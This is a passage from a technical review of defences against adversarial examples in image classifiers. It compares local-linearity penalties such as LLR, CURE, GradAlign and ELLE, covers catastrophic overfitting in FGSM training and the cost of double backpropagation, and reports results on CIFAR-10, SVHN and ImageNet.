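| LLR, linearity term only | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% |
| LLR, linearity term only, 2 search steps | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |
| LLR, linearity term only, 1 search step | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| Adversarial training, 2 attack steps | 76.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

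Adversarial training was a point ahead of LLR under the untargeted attack but more than two points behind under the stronger one. Qin and colleagues took adversarial training's larger drop as a sign that the standard method may involve some gradient masking. CURE did better here than in its original paper but still trailed both methods.

LLR's success on CIFAR-10 depended on a thorough search for nonlinearity. The full method used 10 search steps for this network and 15 for a 40-layer version that reached 52.81%, at least as many gradient steps as PGD-10 training takes. With one step, the network again had almost no robustness, so a weak search can fail just as a weak attack can.

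The saving in training time came on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The group trained a 152-layer ResNet at 4/255 using LLR with two search steps, and compared the result with adversarial training that used 30 attack steps. LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 72.7% on clean images, while adversarial training reached 39.7% and 69.2%. They tested only 1,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too small to explain the 7.3-point gap. LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36, both on 128 TPU cores (Google's machine-learning processors). This fivefold speed-up doesn't show that LLR is faster than adversarial training with fewer than 30 steps.

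At a perturbation size of 16/255, LLR needed 10 search steps and had no advantage over adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for an adversarially trained network from earlier work, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1%. The researchers suspected that perturbations this large change what a person sees in the image.

### Stronger baselines and tests

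Adversarial training with few steps soon improved. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a two-step attack and reached 48.43% accuracy under PGD-50-10, whereas Qin and colleagues had got 0% from two-step training. They attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule and the attack's update rule, since their own attack used plain sign steps of ε/2. Their result was also higher than the 44.50% of two-step LLR, even though LLR used a larger network. The evaluation attacks differed, but they thought the gap was too large to be explained by that. CURE's 36.3% on a ResNet-18 was also below the 45.10% they measured for FGSM-RS under a stronger attack.

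The original results for CURE and LLR also predate AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested more than 50 models with AutoAttack and a slightly larger version of it, and found lower accuracy than originally reported for nearly all of them. For 13 models, the difference was over ten points. The early figures for CURE and LLR are therefore best read as upper limits on robust accuracy.

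### Penalizing the Hessian norm

Mustafa and colleagues penalized curvature without the finite-difference approximation. For each gap between the correct class's score and another class's score, they penalized both the gradient and the largest factor by which its Hessian can stretch a vector. Their theory calls for both terms because its lower bound on the size of an adversarial perturbation divides the score gap by the sum of a slope term and a curvature term.

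Ten classes give nine gaps per image, and each gap takes ten search steps, so every update needs 90 Hessian-vector products per image. The group tested the method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images. The method gave more robustness than a penalty on the gradient alone, but on Fashion-MNIST it gave less than adversarial training except at large perturbations.

### Later penalties without their attack

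GradAlign and ELLE add a penalty to FGSM training, and their creators also tried the penalties without it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on clean images with the GradAlign penalty and found no significant improvement in robustness. They concluded that the penalty has to be combined with some form of adversarial training. They also tried CURE's penalty without an attack. In that setting, comparing the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the FGSM point worked better than comparing it with the gradient at a random point.

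Abad Rocamora and colleagues did the same experiment with ELLE on SVHN, training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. At 12/255, the penalty alone gave 5.07% accuracy under PGD-20, and the full method gave 32.17%. These figures come from a single run, but the difference is large. Although normal training gave 0%, 5.07% is still of no practical use, because a classifier that gives every image the most common label would score about 18.5%. The group concluded that training needs information about the adversarial direction as well as linearity enforced uniformly around an image.

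### A loss can be linear and steep

A steep linear loss is easy to attack because FGSM raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues, 2022) divides curvature by slope, partly to distinguish low-curvature networks with small gradients, which are robust, from those with steep gradients.

Cross-entropy limits how steep a linear loss can be, because it is never negative. If stepping towards the FGSM corner raises the predicted loss by some amount, stepping the opposite way lowers it by the same amount. The actual loss there is at most γ above the prediction and can't be below zero, so

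$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 \;\le\; \ell(x)+\gamma, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\le\;2\,\ell(x)+2\gamma$$

Qin and colleagues proved a related bound differently, and it explains why their linearity term worked quite well by itself. But even with γ = 0, the loss can double, which squares the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.6 can therefore fall to 0.36, which is an error when there are two classes. LLR's slope term helps with such images. It added 1.75 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet, where networks tend to be less certain.

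This limit holds only if the loss is nearly linear everywhere in the cube, and penalties that use random points don't guarantee that. A linear classifier with two classes shows how much they can miss. Suppose that it has 3,072 weights of equal size, and that its score for the correct class is 5 on some image, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Suppose also that FGSM lowers the score by 10, to −5. The loss then rises from 0.007 to 5.007, and the classifier is wrong. The three penalties respond very differently:

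- **GradAlign:** The gradient of a linear classifier points the same way at every image, so the misalignment is exactly zero, however large the weights are.
- **ELLE:** A random point of the cube typically changes the score by only about 0.1, because the effects of the pixels mostly cancel. The loss is almost straight over such a short range. Even with the λ of 20,000 that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used for long SVHN runs, the average penalty is only about 0.00001.
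- **LLR:** The gradient at the clean image predicts a loss of 0.07 at the FGSM corner, so the linearization error there is about 4.93, and a successful search would find it.

CURE would also detect the problem if its step reached the FGSM corner, because the gradient there is 148 times as long as at the clean image. A deep network is far more complicated than this classifier, but the experiments show the same pattern. CURE and LLR, which test a damaging direction, gave substantial robustness without an attack, while the penalties based on random points gave little.

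### Adding the attack back

FGSM training penalizes the slope of the loss, which these penalties do not. If the loss is nearly linear, its value at the FGSM corner is approximately the clean loss plus ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, so lowering that value reduces both the clean loss and the slope in the worst direction. The penalty only has to keep the approximation accurate, so it can use random points and skip LLR's search. GradAlign and ELLE both combine FGSM training with a penalty in this way. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) similarly uses LLR's linearization error in single-step training, measuring it at the FGSM perturbation instead of searching for the worst point.

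## How does GradAlign prevent catastrophic overfitting?

GradAlign adds each training image's gradient misalignment to the FGSM training loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared single-step methods in 2020, and only GradAlign produced a robust network at 16/255 without early stopping.

### One training update

The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y;\theta) + \lambda\Big(1-\frac{g^\top g'}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}\Big)\Big]$$

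where g is the input gradient at the clean image, g′ is the input gradient at x + η, and the fraction is the cosine between them. The noise η is a uniformly random point of the cube [−ε, ε]ᵈ, and d is the number of pixel values. One update has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the clean image x.
2. Form the FGSM example x + ε sign(g) and clip its pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
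3. Draw a random η and compute the gradient g′ at x + η.
4. Compute the cosine c between g and g′, and multiply 1 − c by λ.
5. Add the result to the loss at the FGSM example, and change the weights to lower the sum.

Step 5 treats the FGSM perturbation as a constant but differentiates the cosine with respect to the weights. Because g and g′ are themselves gradients, this requires double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

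The penalty acts only on the directions of the gradients. Its derivative with respect to g′ is

$$\frac{\partial(1-c)}{\partial g'} = -\frac{1}{\|g'\|}\left(\frac{g}{\|g\|}-c\,\frac{g'}{\|g'\|}\right)$$

The derivative of the penalty with respect to g′ is orthogonal to g′, so a small step that lowers the penalty turns g′ towards g without changing its length. The derivative is zero when the gradients are aligned and, for a given length of g′, grows with the angle between them until they are orthogonal. The penalty therefore has little effect on a network that is already locally linear and a stronger effect on one that is starting to lose local linearity.

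On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. When alignment falls from 0.95 to 0.05, as in the collapse described earlier, the penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.19 with the smaller λ and from 0.1 to 1.9 with the larger. Pan found that the ordinary training loss hardly changes between robust and collapsed weights, so the penalty adds a slope between them that the loss lacks.

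FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and the cosine c between the gradients at the clean image and a nearby point gives a rough idea of how many signs differ. If the entries of the two gradients behave like pairs of correlated normal variables with mean zero, the share of pixels whose gradient sign differs is arccos(c)/π. That share is about 10% when c is 0.95 and 48% when c is 0.05, close to the 50% expected by chance.

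### Why the second point is random

As described earlier, Andriushchenko and Flammarion computed the second gradient at a random point because the alignment measured there tracked how closely FGSM matched PGD. Another candidate is the corner that FGSM attacks, since that is where FGSM goes wrong. They tried this too, and it also prevented catastrophic overfitting, with similar results.

The similar results are somewhat surprising because a random direction can miss much of the curvature. Measurements by Teymourian and colleagues suggest why random directions still work. Before a collapse, PertAlign, their measure of the cosine between gradients along the attack direction, was often lower than gradient alignment, which is consistent with the loss curving more in adversarial directions. During the collapse, the gap disappeared. The loss was then strongly curved in almost every direction, so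 the curvature could be detected using a random point.

It is less clear whether this also holds for larger images. A reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper asked whether GradAlign's random sampling could be a problem for high-dimensional inputs, since LLR instead searches for the worst violation of linearity. A typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

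### A network with four filters

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the nonlinearity to its source in the four-filter network, which is small enough to inspect. It has 3 × 3 filters followed by a ReLU and one fully connected layer. During FGSM training at 10/255, the network collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the ResNet-18. Its loss under PGD rose about tenfold while its loss under FGSM fell.

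The filter that amplified noise was a variant of the Laplace filter, which subtracts a pixel's neighbours from the pixel. The simplest version weights the centre pixel by 4 and its four nearest neighbours by −1 each. It outputs zero on a patch of constant brightness, but uniform noise of up to 10/255 per pixel gives the output a standard deviation of 0.10. A filter that averages all nine pixels outputs 0.5 on a patch of brightness 0.5, and the same noise changes this by only about 0.008. The noise can therefore easily switch a ReLU that follows the Laplace filter, whereas a ReLU that follows the averaging filter stays on.

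In the trained network, the Laplace filter's output was negative on most patches of a clean image, so the ReLU was off there. Random noise turned it on for nearly half of the patches, which drives the cosine towards zero according to the formula given earlier.

The filter kept its direction until the end of training, but its incoming and outgoing weights grew much larger than those of the other three filters, so it dominated both the prediction and the input gradient. Setting the filter to zero brought gradient alignment back to 0.71, its value before the collapse. This shows that the filter was responsible for most of the lost linearity, but it doesn't prove that the edited network was robust again.

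Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and the same radius. FGSM training again produced a noise-sensitive Laplace filter, and training with GradAlign did not. This fits how GradAlign works, since a filter that amplifies noise makes the gradient at x + η differ from the gradient at x, and GradAlign penalizes that difference.

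Another of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's reviewers pointed out that the experiment doesn't explain why FGSM training favours such a filter. One possible reason is that neighbouring pixels in an FGSM perturbation often move in opposite directions, so a filter that amplifies such fine-grained patterns could help the network recognize the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they penalized the misalignment of the whole network instead of constraining its filters.

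### Why FGSM training starts well

The Laplace filter appears only after some training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a network with random weights has well-aligned gradients, at least if it has a single convolutional layer. Their lemma assumes normally distributed weights, zero biases and pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As the number of patches k and the number of filters m go to infinity,

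$$\lim_{k,m\to\infty}\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\;\ge\;\max\left\{1-\sqrt2\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\Big[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|,\,z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\Big]^{1/2},\;0.5\right\}$$

where w is a random filter and z a random patch.

In the proof, the output weights are independent with mean zero, so the contributions of pairs of different filters average out. This leaves the share of active ReLU units that stay active when the noise is added, weighted by the squared length of their filters. An active unit switches off only if the noise lowers the filter's response by more than ⟨w, z⟩, its response to the clean patch. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, the probability of this is at most exp(−⟨w, z⟩²/(2ε²‖w‖²)). The lower bound of 0.5 holds for any radius because the noise is symmetric, so an active unit stays active at least half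 the time.

For a random filter scaled to length 1, the response to a random patch has a root mean square of 0.58, or 18 times 8/255, so the noise rarely switches a unit on or off. In a simulation with 100 patches and four filters, the alignment and the lower bound both stayed between 0.7 and 1 for every radius up to 0.1, or about 25/255.

This explains why FGSM is a good attack early in training. The four-filter network's alignment fell far below the floor of 0.5 only because its weights were no longer random after training. The lemma doesn't cover deep networks, but the two researchers measured an alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, which is consistent with it. GradAlign therefore only has to preserve the local linearity that the network starts with.

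### Random starts make the attack shorter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used linearity to explain why the random start of FGSM-RS helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the perturbations more diverse, since plain FGSM uses only the corners of the cube. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on PGD-10 perturbations moved to the nearest corner. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so perturbations from inside the cube were unnecessary.

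They argued that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. After a sign step of size α from a random point, followed by clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With the usual step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square size of an FGSM-RS perturbation is 0.89ε per coordinate, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost the same as the 45.60% for FGSM-RS. Plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%, also with early stopping.

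GradAlign keeps the full step and makes the loss closer to linear, so that the linear prediction is more accurate over that step. A shorter perturbation would also stay in the region where the prediction is accurate, but the network would then train on a weaker attack than the one it has to resist.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

For the main comparison, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 epochs on SVHN. They used five random seeds per setting and no early stopping. The table gives average accuracies under PGD-50-10 at the radius used in training.

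| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in all four settings, and the standard deviation over seeds was at most 0.7 points. In further CIFAR-10 runs, the network didn't collapse at 24/255 or 32/255 either, although its clean accuracy at 32/255 was only 23.07%. Training for up to 200 epochs at 8/255 didn't cause a collapse.

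Preventing the collapse didn't make FGSM training as good as PGD-10 training. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 2.5 points at 8/255 and 4.4 at 16/255, but on SVHN it was 10 and 14 points. The SVHN result at 12/255 was only 5.5 points better than giving every image the most common label. Two-step PGD training also beat GradAlign at 8/255 on both datasets.

Two choices in the experiment may have favoured GradAlign. The researchers selected λ on the test sets and measured robust accuracy on only 1,000 test images. Niu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 runs with the same λ and the full test set. Robust accuracy was 47.14% at 8/255 and 27.00% at 16/255, which confirmed the original result, though accuracy at the larger radius was about two points lower. They also trained a much wider network, a WideResNet-28-10, at 8/255. Its robust accuracy fell to 0% with FGSM-RS, but was 48.95% with GradAlign and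 54.58% with PGD-10.

In their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao reimplemented GradAlign and compared it with plain FGSM at identical settings. GradAlign had higher accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 (47.99% vs. 37.28%), its 100-class version CIFAR-100 (25.37% vs. 16.62%), and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes (17.87% vs. 14.87%). The benchmark keeps the best checkpoint of each run, so these differences show what GradAlign adds to early stopping.

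Teymourian and colleagues argued that GradAlign constrains the network too much, particularly in directions that are not adversarial, and that this lowers clean accuracy. The 2020 results only partly support this. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.00% with GradAlign and 84.32% with FGSM-RS, but it was also only 81.88% with PGD-10 training, which doesn't use the penalty. Much of the loss therefore seems to come with robustness itself. On SVHN at 12/255, GradAlign's clean accuracy was four percentage points higher than PGD-10's.

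### Is the robustness real?

A penalty on input gradients could produce gradient masking, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested their CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack. At 8/255, accuracy was 44.54% with GradAlign and 42.80% with FGSM-RS. Both accuracies were two to three points lower than under PGD-50-10, which is normal for robust networks at this radius.

At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy dropped further, from 28.88% to 20.56%. PGD-10 training had a similar drop in Niu and colleagues' repetition. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, from 32.86% to 25.48%, while GradAlign's fell by 8.4 points, from 27.00% to 18.56%. PGD-50-10 therefore overestimates robustness at this radius in general, and GradAlign adds at most about a point to this overestimate.

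There is also some direct evidence that GradAlign works by keeping the gradients aligned. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) compared four versions of FGSM training at 16/255: with GradAlign, with a penalty that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality, with both, and with neither. In the two with GradAlign, local linearity stayed high and robustness didn't decline. In the other two, local linearity fell considerably and the network collapsed, then later recovered. The orthogonality penalty didn't prevent the fall in linearity, so this general constraint on the weights couldn't replace a penalty on the gradients.

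### When FGSM training doesn't collapse

GradAlign does not help when FGSM training is already stable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this when they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at three perturbation radii. The table gives accuracies under PGD-50-10.

| Radius ε | FGSM | FGSM-RS | FGSM + GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 30.5% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.3% |

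Plain FGSM didn't collapse at any of the three radii, and adding GradAlign changed its robust accuracy by less than a percentage point. At 2/255 and 4/255, gradient alignment declined gradually over the epochs, much as it does in PGD training on CIFAR-10.

It is odd that FGSM-RS failed at 6/255, because a random start postpones the collapse to larger radii on CIFAR-10, whereas here it seemed to cause one after about three epochs. This may have been an unlucky run, but ImageNet training takes too much computation to repeat over many seeds. Two of the reviewers asked for ImageNet tests at radii such as 8/255 or 16/255, where FGSM might collapse. Without such a test, the ImageNet results show that GradAlign does no harm on large images, but not that it can prevent a collapse there.

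Fine-tuning gives a similar result. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared fast methods for adversarially fine-tuning networks on new datasets. Plain FGSM and FGSM with GradAlign reached the same average robustness, but GradAlign took 51.1% more time.

Even on CIFAR-10, GradAlign's benefit depends on whether training with the chosen attack is prone to collapse. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign to two-step PGD training at 16/255, average robust accuracy rose from 9.92% to 29.80%, because some runs without it had collapsed. At 8/255, where two-step training was stable, GradAlign lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 48.43% to 47.76%.

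### Does ignoring gradient length help?

Gradient penalties other than GradAlign can also stabilize FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried two older ones, both originally meant to replace adversarial training. One is the squared length of the gradient at the clean image, ‖∇ℓ(x)‖². The other is CURE's squared gradient difference, which they measured between the clean image and the FGSM corner. They tuned λ separately for each penalty and radius, and ran five seeds on CIFAR-10.

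| Penalty added to FGSM | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-50-10, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-50-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 77.47% | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 56.44% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| CURE | 80.20% | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 62.39% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse and gave similar robustness. At 16/255, CURE still prevented it but was 3.5 points behind GradAlign. The penalty on gradient length was unreliable at 16/255, where its standard deviation of 11.2 points suggests that only some runs collapsed.

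Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought that GradAlign did better mainly because it depends only on the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths. A good argument for this is that FGSM training already shortens the gradients, which alone lowers CURE's penalty but not GradAlign's. The best values of λ also fit this explanation. As the perturbation size increased from 8/255 to 16/255, CURE's best λ rose from 700 to 20,000, a factor of 29, while GradAlign's rose by a factor of 10.

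But the comparison with the gradient-length penalty provides little evidence for or against this explanation. That penalty uses the gradient at only one point, so it doesn't directly stop the gradient from changing direction elsewhere in the cube. It could fail for this reason even if its dependence on length did no harm.

The comparison with CURE is more informative, because CURE also compares gradients at two points. The two methods use different second points, but this probably matters little, since GradAlign worked about equally well with the FGSM corner. A more serious difficulty is that GradAlign's cosine ignores both the overall scale of the gradients and curvature parallel to the gradient. Parallel curvature usually doesn't harm FGSM, so CURE may lose robustness by suppressing it. Dividing CURE's penalty by the squared length of the gradient would remove the effect of scale but still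 penalize parallel curvature. Comparing that version with GradAlign would show which of the two matters.

At 16/255, CURE's clean accuracy was 3.9 points higher than GradAlign's, and its robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower. GradAlign's higher robust accuracy may therefore come partly from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, rather than from a better penalty.

A length-dependent penalty can also match GradAlign at 8/255. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* added a linearization-error penalty to single-step training and reached 49.6% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 46.8% for GradAlign. Under AutoAttack the two were almost equal, at 44.3% and 44.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the method also changes the loss that the training attack maximizes. CURE also came close to GradAlign at 8/255, so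 a test at 16/255 would be more informative.

Niu and colleagues showed that training can avoid catastrophic overfitting at 16/255 without comparing gradients. Their first variant, LogitAlign, creates one FGSM example from the clean image and another from a noisy copy, and penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the two. It was slightly more robust than GradAlign and took about half the training time. They then dropped the penalty and ran FGSM training on noisy images, with noise of up to 3ε per pixel. This version, NoiseAug, reached 29.40% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 16/255 and 21.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 27.00% and 18.56% for GradAlign in the same study.

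NoiseAug also raised gradient alignment during training, so its success is consistent with the idea that local linearity protects against the collapse. But it shows that preventing the collapse doesn't require a penalty that ignores gradient length. It also challenges the account of random starts given above, because NoiseAug adds noise without shortening the FGSM step. Niu and colleagues proposed that GradAlign works by making the network less sensitive to noise. They found that GradAlign and NoiseAug both made the network's internal features, and the gradients of those features, more similar between clean and noisy images at every layer they examined. This fits the four-filter experiment, where the filter that amplified noise was the one that destroyed the alignment.

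## Why do gradient penalties triple the cost, and can that be avoided?

GradAlign makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this slowdown in 2020 on an NVIDIA V100 GPU and found roughly the same factor on ImageNet. They attributed the slowdown to double backpropagation and hoped that later penalties could stabilize training without it. Several later methods do so by comparing loss values or network outputs instead of gradients.

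### Differentiating a gradient

Backpropagation normally computes how each weight affects the loss. GradAlign's penalty depends on input gradients, which themselves come from a backward pass through every layer. To lower the penalty, training has to compute how each weight affects those gradients, which requires differentiating the backward pass as well. Drucker and Le Cun introduced this technique in 1992 to penalize large input gradients, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to adversarial examples.

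A network with a single weight w shows the difference. Let z = wx, and let the loss be ½z². The backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to z, which is z itself, and multiplies it by w to get the input gradient, wz = w²x. If the penalty is the square of this gradient, it equals w⁴x², and its derivative with respect to w is 4w³x². Half of that derivative comes from the w that multiplies x in the forward pass, and the other half from the w that multiplies z in the backward pass. With w = 2 and x = 1, the penalty is 16 and its derivative is 16 + 16 = 32. Ordinary backpropagation does not need to track how the backward pass depends on w.

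Every weight matrix in a deep network has the same two uses. In the forward pass, layer j multiplies its input x_{j−1} by W_j and adds a bias to get z_j, then applies the activation function to get x_j. In the backward pass, the gradient gets multiplied by the transpose of W_j on its way back to the image. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treated the two passes as one network of twice the depth and derived the rules for backpropagating through it. Computing the weight gradient of a penalty takes five steps:

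1. Run the image through the network and store every z_j and x_j.
2. Run a backward pass down to the image to get the input gradient, and store the intermediate gradients of every layer too.
3. Compute the penalty, then backpropagate through step 2. Step 2 ran from the last layer to the first, so this pass runs from the first to the last.
4. Backpropagate through step 1, from the last layer to the first, because the gradients in step 2 depended on the stored z_j and on the network's output.
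5. For each weight matrix, add the contribution from its use in step 1 to the contribution from its use in step 2.

Memory use grows because steps 3 to 5 need both the activations from step 1 and the intermediate gradients from step 2. This roughly doubles the values stored for each image at which training differentiates a gradient. To train with GradAlign on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to reduce the batch size from 224 to 180 images in the second stage of training and from 128 to 100 in the third.

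In ReLU networks, some terms in step 4 vanish because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, but the number of passes stays the same. Etmann showed that step 4 disappears completely if the penalty uses the gradient of a logit. GradAlign still needs step 4 because it uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the softmax.

The input gradient of a ReLU network also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Double backpropagation treats the current pattern of active units as fixed, so the derivative of the penalty does not include these jumps. Training can shrink the weights of a filter that amplifies noise, like the one in the four-filter network, and so reduce the misalignment, but the derivative contains no direct information about how to stop the filter's units from switching. Etmann argued that the jumps do little harm in practice because averaging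 over a batch smooths them out, and demonstrated this on a small network that approximated a sine curve.

### Where the factor of three comes from

Etmann counted the multiplications by a layer's weights, which take most of the time in a convolutional network. A network with L layers needs 2L − 1 of them for ordinary training and 4L − 1 if the training loss includes a penalty on its own input gradient. These counts omit the products that give the weight gradients in step 5, which take a similar amount of work in a convolutional layer. With those products included, each part of a training update requires the following number of layer operations.

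| Computation | Layer operations |
|---|---|
| FGSM attack (one forward pass, one backward pass to the image) | 2L |
| Weight gradient of the loss at one image | 3L − 1 |
| Weight gradient of a penalty, for each input gradient in it | 6L − 1 |

Plain FGSM training takes 2L + (3L − 1) = 5L − 1 operations. GradAlign's penalty contains two input gradients, and FGSM can reuse the one at the clean image. The total is 2(6L − 1) + (3L − 1) = 15L − 3, exactly three times as many. The exact match with the measured factor is partly luck, because the calculation treats all operations as equally long and leaves out the GPU's other work. Other measurements vary around this factor. For example, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports 3.3 minutes per epoch for GradAlign and 1.3 for FGSM, a factor of 2.5.

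CURE has the same problem. Its finite difference, often described as a way to save computation, avoids forming the Hessian by comparing the gradients at two points. But the penalty is still a function of both gradients, so training has to backpropagate through both backward passes. LLR also needs double backpropagation because its linearization error contains the gradient at the clean image. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed forward and backward passes separately, GradAlign, CURE and LLR all had much longer backward passes than FGSM training.

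### A slope from two loss values

The slope of a function along a line can be estimated from its values at two points, without computing any derivative. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, used this to penalize the length of the input gradient:

$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\big[\ell(x+h\,d)-\ell(x)\big]^2 \approx \|g\|^2, \qquad d=\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

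Here g is the input gradient at the clean image, and h is a small step, set to 0.01. An ordinary backward pass gives the direction d, which training then treats as a constant. The left-hand side contains only two loss values, so a second ordinary backward pass gives its weight gradient. In the one-weight example, with w = 2 and x = 1, the estimated penalty is 16.16 instead of 16, and its derivative is 32.32 instead of 32.

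Treating d as a constant introduces no error, even though the gradient's direction depends on the weights. Because d is the direction of steepest ascent, turning it slightly doesn't change the slope to first order, so the omitted part of the derivative is zero. The only error comes from the finite step.

For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, Finlay and Oberman replaced d with the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. Up to a constant factor, the estimate then gives the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum determines how much FGSM can raise a linear loss.

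In one set of experiments, finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Training a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the gradient penalty took 5.15 hours on a consumer GPU, compared with 2.06 hours for ordinary training and 12.10 hours for adversarial training with seven attack steps. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 on four GPUs took 33.9 hours with the penalty and 20.3 hours without it.

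The faster penalty was less effective than adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four attacks and counted the strongest result for each image. At 8/255, accuracy was 41.3% with the penalty and 54.0% with adversarial training. They describe the gap as about 5%, but at this radius it was 12.7 points. Clean accuracy was higher with the penalty, at 91.0% compared with 83.7%.

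The gap may arise partly because this penalty lowers the slope of the loss but does little about its curvature. Finlay and Oberman's theory requires both a small gradient and a small linearization error. They suggested that the finite difference also controls the linearization error, because curvature between the two points affects the estimate. But a step of 0.01, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about 0.05/255. Such a short step gives almost no information about whether the loss is still linear at 8/255.

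### Why GradAlign can't use the same shortcut

GradAlign uses the directions of two gradients, but the difference between two loss values measures the slope in only one direction. Estimating a full gradient this way would take one extra loss value for each color channel of each pixel. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculated that estimating both GradAlign gradients would take 6,146 loss values for a CIFAR-10 image and 497,666 for a 288 × 288 ImageNet image.

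They also considered a cheaper estimate, which measures the slope along one random direction u and uses that slope times u as the gradient. If the second gradient comes from another random direction v, the cosine between the two estimates is

$$\mathrm{sign}(s_u s_v)\,\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where s_u and s_v are the measured slopes. The sizes of the slopes cancel, so the weights affect this cosine only through a sign. A sign is constant except where it flips, which makes the derivative zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Avoiding double backpropagation therefore required a different measure of nonlinearity.

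### ELLE

Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed the three-point error for this purpose in 2024. Their method, ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement), adds this error to the FGSM training loss. For each image x in a batch, one update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at x and form the FGSM example.
2. Draw two random points x_a and x_b from the cube and a random fraction α, which together fix the intermediate point x_c.
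3. Compute the squared three-point error from the losses at x_a, x_b and x_c.
4. Multiply the squared error by λ, add it to the loss at the FGSM example, and update the weights to lower the sum.

Writing e for the three-point error before squaring, the weight gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla_\theta\, e^2 = 2e\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_b)\big]$$

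All three terms in the brackets are weight gradients. The penalty contains no input gradient, so a normal backward pass is enough. The only input gradient in the update is the one that FGSM uses, and training treats the resulting perturbation as a constant.

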